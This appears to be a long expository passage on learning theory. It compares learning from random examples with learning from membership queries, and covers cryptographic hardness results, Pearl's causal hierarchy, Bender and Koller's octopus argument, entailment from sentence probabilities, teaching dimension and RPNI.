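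Servedio explains that monotone DNF formulas are essentially as hard to learn from random examples alone as DNF formulas in general. We can replace each switch with two, one that matches the original and one that is its opposite, so exactly one switch in each pair is on in every example. The condition "switch 5 is off" then becomes "the second switch for 5 is on", and rewriting every "off" condition this way makes the formula monotone. So a program that could learn monotone formulas from any source of random examples could also learn all DNF formulas that way.

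The questioning learner would turn off both switches of a pair. That setting doesn't correspond to anything in the original problem, so the original examples can't supply the answer. Eve failed with the fake lists of numbers for the same reason.

Peng (2026), in *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations*, compares learners with and without questions on a problem based on noisy parity. If we write each setting of the 100 switches with its correct label at the end, we get a set of 2¹⁰⁰ rows with 101 digits each. This set is a linear subspace, which means that adding any two rows digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives another row in the set. If we then permanently flip a small fraction of the labels, a random row from the altered set is practically the same as a noisy parity example.

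The learner in Peng's problem sees only an altered set and has to find a subspace that covers the original with a few shifted copies. The subspace can't be larger than the original set, so the learner can't just choose the space of all rows. Peng's hardness proof gives each row several settings, with a label for each, so that even a rough solution narrows the secret down to a short list. Polynomially many random rows contain enough information for a rough solution. But if noisy parity is hard, no polynomial-time learner can find such a solution from random rows alone, even when only one original set is possible.

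With membership queries, a polynomial-time learner can reach the same accuracy. It can add three rows it has seen and ask whether the sum is in the altered set. Because the correct rows are closed under addition, such questions help it find where the structure has survived. When the alterations amount to a third of the original set's size and the learner doesn't know that size, a rough solution is still easy to find, but Peng shows that recovering the original exactly can take exponentially many questions.

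### When questions don't help

Valiant's point that a secret key can hide a rule even from a learner that asks questions relies on pseudorandom functions. In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build these, assuming that certain basic cryptographic tools exist. The key selects one function from a large family and makes it easy to compute. Without the key, no polynomial-time program can tell the function from a random one, even by querying its value at inputs the program chooses.

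To see why such functions must be hard to learn, suppose a learner could predict them with 90% accuracy after a million questions. We could run it on an unknown function and test it on 100 new inputs. On a truly random function, it can only guess, and its chance of getting 75 or more right is less than one in a million. On a pseudorandom function, it would almost certainly get at least 75 right. We could therefore use the learner to tell the two kinds apart, which is supposed to be impossible. The argument holds even when all inputs are equally likely.

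In a 1995 paper, Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov extended Kearns and Valiant's argument by using ciphers that stay secure even if the attacker can have other encrypted messages decrypted. They showed that Boolean formulas and context-free grammars are hard to learn even with membership queries, under assumptions about factoring and related problems. The result does not cover single automata, which L* can learn.

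For DNF formulas, they proved that membership queries make no difference to whether a polynomial-time learner exists, as long as a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. Suppose Quinn has a program that learns DNF formulas by asking questions, and Pat has only random labelled settings. Pat can use Quinn's program like this:

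1. Pat creates a signature key, signs each setting and gives the program the signed versions with their labels.
2. Pat treats the target as a new rule. It gives the original label to anything with a valid signature and "yes" to everything else. If each signed item also includes the steps of the signature check, this rule is still a DNF formula of polynomial size, because a short condition can detect any wrong step.
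3. When the program asks about an item without a valid signature, Pat answers "yes".
4. When it asks about an item with a valid signature, the item must be one of Pat's own examples, because the program can't forge signatures. Pat looks up the label.

Pat can answer every question knowing only the random examples. If the program succeeds, Pat has learned the original formula without asking anyone. So if DNF formulas are learnable in polynomial time with questions, they are also learnable in polynomial time without them.

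This result depends on an unusual source of examples, in which every item carries a signature. In the 1990s, Jeffrey Jackson built on Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm to show that a learner with membership queries can learn DNF formulas in polynomial time when all settings are equally likely. The best method Servedio gives for random examples alone takes about n^(log n) steps in that case. It can ignore long conditions, since one that involves 30 switches holds for only about one setting in a billion. For arbitrary sources, the best known running time grows roughly like 2^(n^(1/3)).

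Automata may also be easier to learn when the distribution of strings isn't chosen by an adversary. Giapitzakis and colleagues describe a 2010 result by Angluin and co-authors that even automata with randomly chosen connections are hard to learn with statistical queries if an adversary picks the distribution. It was left open whether they are also hard to learn when all strings are equally likely.

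### What the results assume

If P = NP, a computer could quickly find a small circuit that fits any set of examples from a circuit of that size, and polynomially many random examples would then be enough to learn from. So a proof that random examples can hide such a rule from every efficient learner would also prove P ≠ NP, which nobody has done. The results instead rely on the difficulty of particular problems:

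| Target | Why random examples are thought not to be enough | With membership queries |
|---|---|---|
| Small automata | Factoring or related problems are hard | Polynomial time |
| Monotone DNF formulas | Random constraint problems are hard | Polynomial time |
| Rules that depend on log₂ n switches | Learning with errors, a lattice problem, takes exponential time | Polynomial time |
| Parity with 10% wrong labels | Decades of attempts have failed | Polynomial time |
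| Peng's altered subspaces | Noisy parity is hard | Polynomial time for a fixed level of alteration |
| Semiautomata | Proved without assumptions, but only for statistical queries | One question per state and symbol |

The result on monotone formulas relies on random constraint problems, which consist of many randomly chosen conditions on a set of variables. With enough conditions, almost certainly no assignment satisfies them all, but proving this for a particular list seems to be hard. Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz used an early assumption of this type in 2014, but it proved false within about a year, when other researchers found an efficient method for the problem. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz then obtained similar results for DNF formulas from a weaker and more standard assumption, which Servedio says has withstood considerable scrutiny.

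The assumption that factoring is hard is older but also unproven. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the running time of the fastest known method as roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps for a number with n digits. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms, but they said the weaknesses don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The reporter Derek Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor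 the government has revealed whether the findings break the affected systems or only weaken them. Claims that RSA is broken are therefore speculation.

If RSA turned out to be weak, Kearns and Valiant's argument could use a lattice-based cipher instead. In Oded Regev's cipher, an encrypted bit is a list of numbers. The key holder multiplies each by a secret number, adds up the results and takes the remainder after division by some number q. A remainder near 0 means the bit is 0, and one near q/2 means it is 1. An automaton can do this in one pass by tracking the running remainder, and q is small enough that it needs only polynomially many states, so an efficient learner for automata would break this cipher too.

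Regev's cipher relies on learning with errors. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) describes how closely this problem resembles noisy parity. The main difference is that noisy parity uses only 0 and 1, while learning with errors uses remainders after division by a whole number q and errors that are usually small. A fast method for one would not necessarily solve the other.

Anthropic also found a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems with extra algebraic structure, whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reports no improved attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or otherwise. Some of the new findings strengthen the case that unstructured lattices are secure. Regev's cipher and Vardi's result about rules that depend on log₂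 n switches both use the unstructured version of learning with errors.

In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption that certain constraint problems take a number of steps exponential in the number of variables. This removes the premise of some theorems about learning, including one that Servedio cites about how quickly a learner can find small decision trees if it must express its hypotheses as DNF formulas. None of the results in the table assumes the hypothesis, and a method that beats exponential time can still be far slower than a polynomial one. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

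## Causes and meanings that observation leaves undetermined

With unlimited computing power, Eve could have worked out Alice's key from random examples. But no amount of computing can distinguish two possible worlds that produce exactly the same data. This can happen when the worlds differ in what causes what, and perhaps when they differ in what words mean.

### Two machines with the same record

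Suppose a glass case contains a red lamp and a green lamp, and a machine inside resets them once a minute. Someone outside records them for many years. Each lamp is on half the time, and the two match in 80% of the minutes.

| | Green on | Green off |
|---|---|---|
| Red on | 40% | 10% |
| Red off | 10% | 40% |

At least two machines would produce this record. In the first, a coin toss sets the red lamp, and the green lamp copies it with 80% probability and otherwise does the opposite. In the second, the coin toss sets the green lamp, and the red lamp copies it in the same way. A longer record only gives more precise estimates of the four percentages, which are the same for both machines.

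Now suppose we open the case and switch the red lamp on by hand. In the first machine, the green lamp still copies the red one, so it comes on 80% of the time. In the second, the green lamp follows its own coin, so it comes on 50% of the time. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. If X = 1 means that the red lamp is on and Y = 1 means that the green lamp is on, then

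P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8 in both machines, but

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

The first line describes the minutes when the red lamp happens to be on, and the second describes what happens when someone turns it on. Turning the red lamp on by hand sixty times is enough to tell the machines apart with 99% reliability. We guess the first machine if the green lamp comes on at least 40 times, and the second otherwise.

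A third machine also fits the record. It has a hidden coin that the red lamp always copies and the green lamp copies with 80% probability, so neither lamp affects the other. Switching the red lamp on by hand can't distinguish this machine from the second, because the green lamp comes on half the time in both. To tell them apart, we also have to switch the green lamp on by hand. The red lamp then comes on 80% of the time in the second machine and 50% in the third.

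### Seeing, doing and imagining

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) places this kind of example in a general theory. In a structural causal model, a separate rule sets each variable from other variables and unobserved background influences, which follow a probability distribution. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. Judea Pearl divided questions about such a model into three layers, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

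Observation and intervention can give opposite impressions. In one example, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. With the drug, all of these patients survive and all the others die. Doctors can't see who is resistant, but they usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, and only resistant patients have that symptom.

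The causal hierarchy theorem shows that, for almost every model, each layer leaves some questions in the next layer unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, since for every model there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

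If the variables in a model are associated, the association can be due to a hidden common cause in the rival model, like the coin in the third machine. If they aren't associated, the rival model can include an effect that occurs only in cases nobody observes. Suppose each patient has a 50% chance of having trait A and, independently, a 50% chance of having trait B. Patients take a treatment if they have both traits or neither, and they recover if they have trait A. The record then shows no association between treatment and recovery. But the treatment might also cure patients who have only trait B. These patients never take it, so the record would look the same as if the treatment did nothing. If the treatment does cure them and everyone took it, three quarters of patients would recover instead of half.

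Two deterministic causal models can match on everything that has happened so far and still predict different effects of an intervention. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies such models.

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't make causal inference from observations impossible. It shows that the inference needs an assumption from outside the data. Suppose a researcher knows that only blood pressure and chance affect who gets the drug. The researcher can then compare patients who have the same blood pressure:

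| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

Weighting the two rows by their shares gives the correct survival rates without an experiment: 25% if everyone takes the drug and 40% if nobody does. But the table can't show that doctors used no other information. The researcher has to learn that some other way, perhaps by asking the doctors.

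Experiments also leave some causal questions unanswered. Suppose half of the treated patients in a trial recover, and so do half of the untreated patients. The treatment may make no difference to anyone, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent recovery in everyone who would have recovered without it. Which is true matters a great deal to a patient who took the treatment and is still ill, but the trial can't show this because no patient can be both treated and untreated.

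### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to find every direct causal link among N variables. In each experiment, a scientist can randomize as many variables as they like, using a separate chance device for each, and observe the rest. In the worst case, the scientist needs

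⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1

experiments, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 1,000 variables, log₂ N is about 9.97, so ten experiments are enough.

The scientist can plan all ten experiments in advance by numbering the variables from 0 to 999 in ten-digit binary. The first experiment randomizes every variable whose number has a 1 as its first digit, the second randomizes every variable whose number has a 1 as its second digit, and so on.

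Any two variables' numbers differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomizes one variable and leaves the other alone. If the randomized variable directly causes the other, the two will stay associated whichever other variables the scientist controls for. If they don't stay associated, there may be a link in the opposite direction or no link at all, because randomizing a variable cuts it off from its usual causes. To find out which, the scientist needs another experiment that leaves the previously randomized variable alone. The plan includes one unless that variable has a 1 in all ten digits. Only number 1,023 does, and it isn't on the list. With 1,024 variables it would be, and the scientist would need an eleventh experiment.

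If the scientist can randomize only one variable at a time, the worst case takes 999 experiments. Eberhardt and colleagues note that choosing the experiments adaptively doesn't reduce this number.

Their result assumes no hidden common causes or feedback loops, unbiased selection of cases, and enough data from each experiment to show exactly which variables are independent. Under the same assumptions, observation alone can reveal some causal directions. If A and B are each associated with C but not with each other, then C must be an effect of both. If C caused either of them, or passed an influence from one to the other, A and B would normally be associated too. But if all 1,000 variables are directly linked to each other, there are no such clues, and the data fit every possible causal order of the variables. The number of possible orders has 2,568 digits.

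A learner can sometimes tell two possible situations apart by choosing where to look. A camera that always faces a life-size photograph of a person from the same spot may record the same image as it would of the real person. If the camera can move to one side, the difference is obvious. Achille and Soatto (2022) argue in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* that a sensor that controls its own observations can identify physical objects in cases where a passive one can't. In their simplified models, this control helps with vision but not with hearing.

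### Reading about other people's experiments

Carl can't open the glass case, but he can read a notebook in which Ben reports switching the red lamp on 60 times. He then has the same evidence as Ben. The causal hierarchy theorem is about whether the data come from observation or intervention, regardless of who intervened. A passive learner can therefore have experimental data, as long as the notebook shows which trials Ben controlled. If it lists only the states of the lamps, Carl can't tell Ben's trials from the machine's normal behaviour.

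Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that a system trained only to fit observed data stays at the layer of seeing, where it can learn which things occur together but not what would happen if someone intervened, however sophisticated its training objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that the internet contains many reports of interventions and their results, from scientific articles to accounts of debugging a program. A system that only reads these reports still receives data about the effects of interventions.

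They also tested whether a passive learner can learn a general method for finding causes. Their first task had five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. The expert, a program, set each variable in turn to a high or low value and measured the effects, then had to make one particular variable as large as possible. The learner was a neural network that never acted during training and only learned to predict the expert's actions.

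In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated. In the test episodes, D was on the strongest causal path to E, and the learner had to run its own experiments and then make E as large as possible. The learner got close to the best possible reward, and its choices were closer to the best strategy than to any of four simpler rules, including two based on correlations.

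Two follow-up tests showed that this success depended on both experimenting and varied training data. When Lampinen and colleagues let the learner only watch the variables before choosing, it did much worse. It had learned how to experiment, but it still needed experiments to find out how each new system worked. The learner also generalized less well when trained on 428 different causal structures instead of the original 1,277, and it did poorly with 195.

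In another task, the learner saw ten variables and a signal showing which five mattered. It learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations that did not appear in training.

Explanations can also supply information that the examples leave out. In one test, the correct object in every training example was unique in colour, in shape and in texture, so the examples fitted three rules equally well. Some learners also had to predict written explanations that mentioned only shape. When the three features later pointed to different objects, these learners usually chose the one with the unique shape, while learners whose explanations mentioned texture chose by texture.

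Lampinen and colleagues tried a similar game with Chinchilla, a 2022 language model trained only to predict text. The model read four sample games in which, for example, only colour or shape ever mattered. It then had to find out by experiment that the third feature, texture, mattered in a new game. It could do this only if the sample games included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had picked the best of ten sets of sample games for each test, so the result shows what the model could do under favourable conditions. All of these tasks were far simpler than most real experiments.

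### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Imitating an expert can go wrong if the expert knows something that the record leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one with a prize inside and one with a frog. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A learner that sees only which box the expert opens and what is inside will find that opening a box always leads to the prize.

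As a prediction about the expert, this is correct. But suppose the learner now has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice in the same way as the expert's, it will conclude that the prize must be in box 1:

P(prize in box 1 | opens box 1) = 1.

The right calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which says nothing about where the prize was beforehand:

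P(prize in box 1 | do(opens box 1)) = 1/2.

Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot with the same problem. It guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its own statement as evidence that they are.

A learner can avoid the mistake by treating its own actions as interventions, but it also has to know the causal structure. Suppose instead that opening a box made the prize appear in it. The record would be the same, but the learner would be right to expect a prize in whichever box it chose.

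The problem doesn't arise if the learner can see everything that guided the expert. An expert who looked into one box before choosing would leave a record that is safe to imitate. This may explain why imitation worked for Lampinen and colleagues. Their expert began with the same series of experiments whatever the causal links were, and the learner could see from the results what it needed for the final choice.

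Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train a model to treat its own actions as interventions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this method requires an expert who is available during training, and that a fixed record of the expert's past actions isn't enough.

### The octopus argument

The best-known argument that text leaves something undetermined is about meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

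The octopus may go undetected as long as the conversation is small talk. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with an object, so it can only reply with vague encouragement. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here.

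Their argument has the following steps:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language. They have in mind what a speaker intends to communicate, such as wanting someone to open a particular window.
2. Language models learn only from form, which means the written or spoken expressions themselves.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to work out the relation between expressions and intentions.
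4. A system that learns only from form therefore can't learn meaning.

The first step is partly a matter of definition. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) connects this step to an old distinction between what an expression means in general and what a speaker means by it on one occasion. Bender and Koller think text is not enough to learn either kind of meaning. The second step doesn't apply to models that also learn from pictures or from acting in the world.

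Most of the disagreement is about the third step. To prove it, we would need two worlds where the messages are the same but the meanings are different. One possibility is a mirror image of the islands, where everything that was on A's left is now on A's right and people use "left" for the side that we call right. A and B would exchange the same messages as before. A few particle physics experiments would come out differently, but A and B don't have the equipment to run them. The octopus can't learn from the messages which side "left" refers to, even by asking, because A would type the same answer in both worlds. It would need something besides the cable, such as an object that it and A could both see.

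It's much harder to find another meaning for "coconut". The messages might mention that coconuts are hard, round and hairy, grow on trees, and float. Any alternative would have to fit all of this, along with everything the messages imply about trees and floating. The octopus also knows from experience that some things are round and some float. Bender and Koller don't show that a second interpretation would fit all the messages equally well, so their argument doesn't establish how much meaning text leaves open.

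The bear story is less convincing today than it was in 2020. When Bender and Koller gave A's request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced a threat. Current models usually give sensible advice in such cases. But a model can give useful written advice about sticks without being able to recognize one, so this success doesn't refute the argument about meaning. Christopher Potts and colleagues wrote in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that they knew of no decisive reason why models trained this way could never understand language, though they didn't think it obvious that such models could.

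### Asking whether two expressions mean the same

Bender and Koller also imagine a model that reads huge amounts of Java code and must work out what the programs do without seeing one run. A natural objection is that programmers write tests. If a program sets x to 3 and then checks that x equals 3, a reader can learn something about what setting a variable does, because programmers usually write checks they expect to pass.

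In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied how much a learner could gain from such checks. They let the learner ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, which is more help than any text could give. After finitely many questions, the learner has to produce a summary of each expression. A second program, which can't ask questions, then uses the summaries of two expressions to decide whether they are equal in a given context.

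This is always possible in a strongly transparent language, where an expression has the same value in every context it can occur in. In simple arithmetic, for example, 2+6 is always 8. To summarize 2+6, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and asks whether each one equals 2+6. The first match is 8, so the summary is the position of "8" in the list. The expression 5+3 gets the same summary, which shows that the two are equal. The search always ends, because it eventually reaches the expression itself, but it can take a huge number of questions.

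Even then, the learner knows which expressions share a meaning but not what that meaning is, or even that the language is about numbers. All the answers would be the same if 2+6 meant laying a two-metre rope end to end with a six-metre rope, and "equal" meant having the same total length.

Most programming languages aren't strongly transparent, because a variable such as x can have different values in different places. Merrill and colleagues constructed a class of small languages where this makes the task impossible. Each language has a hidden constant M, either a whole number or infinity. Its programs contain a function that checks whether a number n, which varies from program to program, is less than M. The learner has to work out when this function has the same value as the expression "True".

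Suppose M is infinite. The learner asks about various values of n, always gets the answer that the function equals "True", and must eventually stop. If the largest n it asked about was 1,000, M could also be 1,001, because the answers would have been the same. But at n = 1,001, the function is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001. The learner produces the same summaries in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

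Merrill and colleagues take this as evidence that models without a connection to the outside world have basic limits. But the answers determine M if the learner can keep asking forever. The difficulty arises because the learner has to stop, as it does for a generator that has to certify its outputs. A learner that only has to succeed in the limit can assume that M is infinite until it gets a "no", then find the exact value by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues also note that halving works from the start if n has an upper limit, as in Ann's game.

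Their appendix contains a case where even infinitely many questions would fail. Suppose Dora and Emil wrote the texts, and the learner can only ask whether at least one of them would say that "the bridge is open" and "the ferry is running" are either both true or both false. In one possible world, both authors think both sentences are false. In another, Dora still thinks so, but Emil thinks the ferry is running. The answer is yes in both worlds because of Dora, so the learner can never find out whether anyone believes the ferry is running. It could easily find out if it were able to ask about Emil alone, or if the texts had the authors' names on them.

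English isn't strongly transparent. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) proves this using referential opacity, where swapping two names for the same thing can change whether a sentence is true. For example, someone may believe that the morning star is a planet without believing that the evening star is, although both are Venus. But the paper also notes that strong transparency guarantees success and may not be necessary, so the theorems don't settle whether a learner could work out which English expressions mean the same.

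### Entailment from the probabilities of sentences

How often sentences occur can also carry information about their meaning. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) studies entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat".

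They started with speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe to be true. For such speakers, a sentence x entails a sentence y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx),

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. In other words, after saying x, the speakers are as likely to say y as to repeat x.

Suppose a third of speakers believe that John has no cats, a third that he has one, and a third that he has two. At each step, a speaker can say any true sentence from the example or stop.

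| John's cats | "At least one" | "At least two" | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Only speakers who believe that John has two cats say "at least two". They are as likely to follow it with "at least one" as to repeat it, and each of the two resulting texts has an overall probability of 1/27. This equality shows that "at least two" entails "at least one". The text "at least one" followed by "at least two" also has a probability of 1/27, but "at least one" said twice has a probability of 13/108, more than three times as high. So "at least one" doesn't entail "at least two". The learner can work this out without observing the cats or knowing what any speaker believes.

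Real people don't choose true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues also considered speakers who try to be informative and brief. If $ marks the end of a text, the test becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

If x entails y, saying y after x adds no information, just as repeating y adds none. The equation holds when speakers avoid the two kinds of redundancy equally.

Text contains the information this test needs, but the test requires accurate probabilities for very rare texts. Merrill and colleagues estimate that getting these probabilities by counting sentences would take about 10 billion training sentences when the tested sentences have four words. For ten-word sentences, it would take about 10¹⁷, or roughly ten million times as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A model that can estimate the probability of texts it hasn't seen may need less data. In an artificial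 language with seven sentences, even a simple model that predicted each word from the previous two did better than counting.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried a similar test on real language models. The test detected entailment well above chance across many models and datasets, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. The researchers concluded that their original account had not allowed for how often people are redundant when they write. The experiment supports the claim that text carries information about entailment, but counts against the original explanation of how it does so.

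A more general theorem in the 2022 paper shows that an ideal language model contains enough information to determine any relation between the meanings of sentences, provided that, for any two possible sets of meanings, at least one text is more likely under one than under the other. The proof doesn't give a method for working out the relation, and there may not be a practical one. The theorem doesn't apply to the octopus's problem with "left" and "right", because every message is exactly as likely in the mirror world as on the original islands.

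## When a written record can replace the asking

Each answer to a membership query is an ordinary labelled example that somebody could write down for another person to read. The octopus, by contrast, could not learn from any message through the cable which side is left.

### The questions and answers form a teaching set

Suppose Ben finds Ann's number, 437,218, by asking 20 questions, then gives Carl a list of the questions and her answers. No other number between 1 and 1,000,000 fits all 20 answers, or Ben couldn't have been sure. So Carl can work out the number without asking Ann anything.

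The same is true of any deterministic learner, meaning one whose next question depends only on the answers so far. Suppose that such a learner always identifies its target exactly, and that it asks q membership queries when the target is c. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, point out that these q questions and answers must form a teaching set for c. We can prove it like this:

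1. Suppose that another member of the class, d, also fits all q answers.
2. We run the learner again with d as the target. Its first question is the same as before, because it hasn't heard any answers yet. The answer is also the same, because d fits the list.
3. The second question is therefore the same too, and so is its answer, and this continues to the end of the list.
4. The learner then stops and names c, as it did before. But the target is now d, so the learner is wrong, although we assumed that it always succeeds.

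If a learner chooses its questions by tossing coins but is never wrong, its record of questions and answers is also a teaching set. The same proof works if we treat the results of the tosses as part of the learner's instructions.

Carl can follow Ben's method step by step, looking up each answer in the list instead of asking Ann, so he doesn't have to search through all the candidates. A record can therefore remove a computational obstacle as well. For example, anyone who reads the 9,000 questions about noisy parity and their answers can find the secret group of switches as quickly as the learner that asked the questions.

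### How short the record can be

Goldman and Kearns define the teaching dimension of a concept class C as the number of examples that the hardest member of the class requires:

TD(C) = the largest value, over all c in C, of the size of the smallest teaching set for c.

If MQ(C) is the number of membership queries that the best learner needs in the worst case, the argument about Ben's list shows that

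TD(C) ≤ MQ(C).

The record can be much shorter than the questioning that produced it. Carl needs only two of Ben's 20 answers: that 437,218 is in the target and that 437,219 is not. Ben needed the other 18 answers to work out that he should ask about those two numbers.

A learner who can only read can sometimes learn faster than one who can ask, and the gap is largest when exactly one of the 2ⁿ binary strings of length n is marked. A learner with membership queries may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions to identify the marked string, but a reader needs only one example, the marked string with the label "yes".

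Goldman and Kearns also work out the teaching dimension of rules that require some switches to be on and others to be off. Suppose a panel has 100 switches, and the lamp is lit when switch 1 is off and switches 2 and 5 are on. Five examples are enough:

- The lamp is lit when only switches 2 and 5 are on.
- It is also lit when every switch except switch 1 is on. The other 97 switches have changed position, so none of them can be part of the rule.
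- Starting from the first setting, the lamp goes out if we flip switch 1, switch 2 or switch 5. These three examples show that all three switches matter.

In general, a rule that involves r of n switches takes r + 2 examples, or n + 1 if every switch matters. With random examples, the PAC bound for 99% accuracy on 100 switches is about 11,400 examples.

| Class | Teaching dimension | Membership queries in the worst case |
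|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs in a row of 1,000,000 positions | 2 | 20 |
| One marked string of 20 binary digits | 1 | 1,048,575 |
| The same, but there may be no marked string | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Required positions for some of 20 switches | 21 | at least 1,048,575 |
| Rectangles on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid | 6 | at least 999,999 |
| Parity functions on 100 switches | 100 | 100 |

The third row shows how much one extra candidate can matter. If no string is marked, the record has to label every string "no", because any string it left out could be the marked one. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever the teaching dimension is at its maximum, |C| − 1, removing a single candidate reduces it to 1. They suggest teaching such a difficult target by first teaching a similar one and then listing the differences.

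A message like that contains more than labelled examples. Goldman and Kearns also exclude codes from the teaching dimension by requiring a record to work for every learner that picks a candidate fitting the examples. Otherwise, Ann and Carl could agree that the first example she shows him is her number. Ordinary writing has no such restriction, so Ann can write "my number is 437,218" and anyone who knows English can read it.

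Even a writer who knows the target may have trouble finding the smallest set of examples that identifies it. Each example rules out some wrong candidates, and finding the fewest that together rule out all of them is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. However, a writer who always picks the example that rules out the most remaining candidates will produce a record within a logarithmic factor of the shortest possible length.

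### Learning an automaton from a good record

No finite list of examples is a teaching set for the class of all finite automata, because some larger machine always fits the same list. L* uses equivalence queries to avoid this problem, but the final "yes" isn't a labelled example. A record can still be enough for a particular learning program.

Such a record is called a characteristic sample. Angluin and Fisman (2024) define it in *Constructing Concise Characteristic Samples for Acceptors of Omega Regular Languages* as a finite set of correctly labelled strings from which the program produces a correct machine. The program must also succeed when given any other correctly labelled strings along with the sample.

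Gold's 1978 paper on the difficulty of fitting automata to examples also contained the first polynomial-time program of this kind. As Björklund, Björklund and Martens describe in *Learning Algorithms*, the program tries to build an observation table, like the one in L*, from the examples it has. If entries are missing, or if the machine built from the table misclassifies an example, the program instead outputs a machine that accepts only the positive examples so far. It therefore does little more than memorize those examples until it has received a characteristic sample.

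A later program, RPNI ("regular positive and negative inference"), generalizes sooner. It starts with a machine that accepts only the positive examples, then merges as many states as it can without accepting a negative example. Suppose the target is the set of strings with an even number of 1s. The record labels 0, 11 and 101 "yes" and 1 "no".

1. The program creates a state for each prefix of a positive example: λ, 0, 1, 10, 11 and 101. The states for 0, 11 and 101 are accepting.
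2. It merges 0 with the starting state λ, which doesn't conflict with the record. The starting state is now accepting, and pressing 0 there changes nothing.
3. It tries to merge 1 with the starting state. The machine would then accept 1, which the record labels "no", so 1 remains a separate state.
4. It tries to merge 10 with the starting state. Then 101 and 1 would lead to the same state, and the machine would again accept 1. The program merges 10 with 1 instead, which also forces 11 and 101 to merge.
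5. It merges 11 with the starting state, and there is no conflict.

The resulting machine has two states. Pressing 1 switches between them and pressing 0 does nothing, so after four examples the machine classifies infinitely many strings correctly. Adding more correctly labelled strings wouldn't change the result, because the four examples already block both wrong merges and no correct example can conflict with the other merges. Björklund and colleagues work through a larger case, in which 12 labelled strings reduce a machine with 14 states to the correct one with four.

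RPNI runs in polynomial time, and *Passive Learning of Regular Data Languages in Polynomial Time and Data* notes that every regular language has a characteristic sample for RPNI whose size is polynomial in the number of states. For a machine with 100 states and two buttons, an observation table that describes the whole machine needs at most 201 prefixes and 99 suffixes, which gives up to 19,899 strings of at most 198 symbols each. The PAC bound was about 100,000 random strings, and there is no known fast way to use them.

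Automata are therefore hard to learn from random examples because of how the examples are chosen. A learner given well-chosen examples doesn't need to ask questions.

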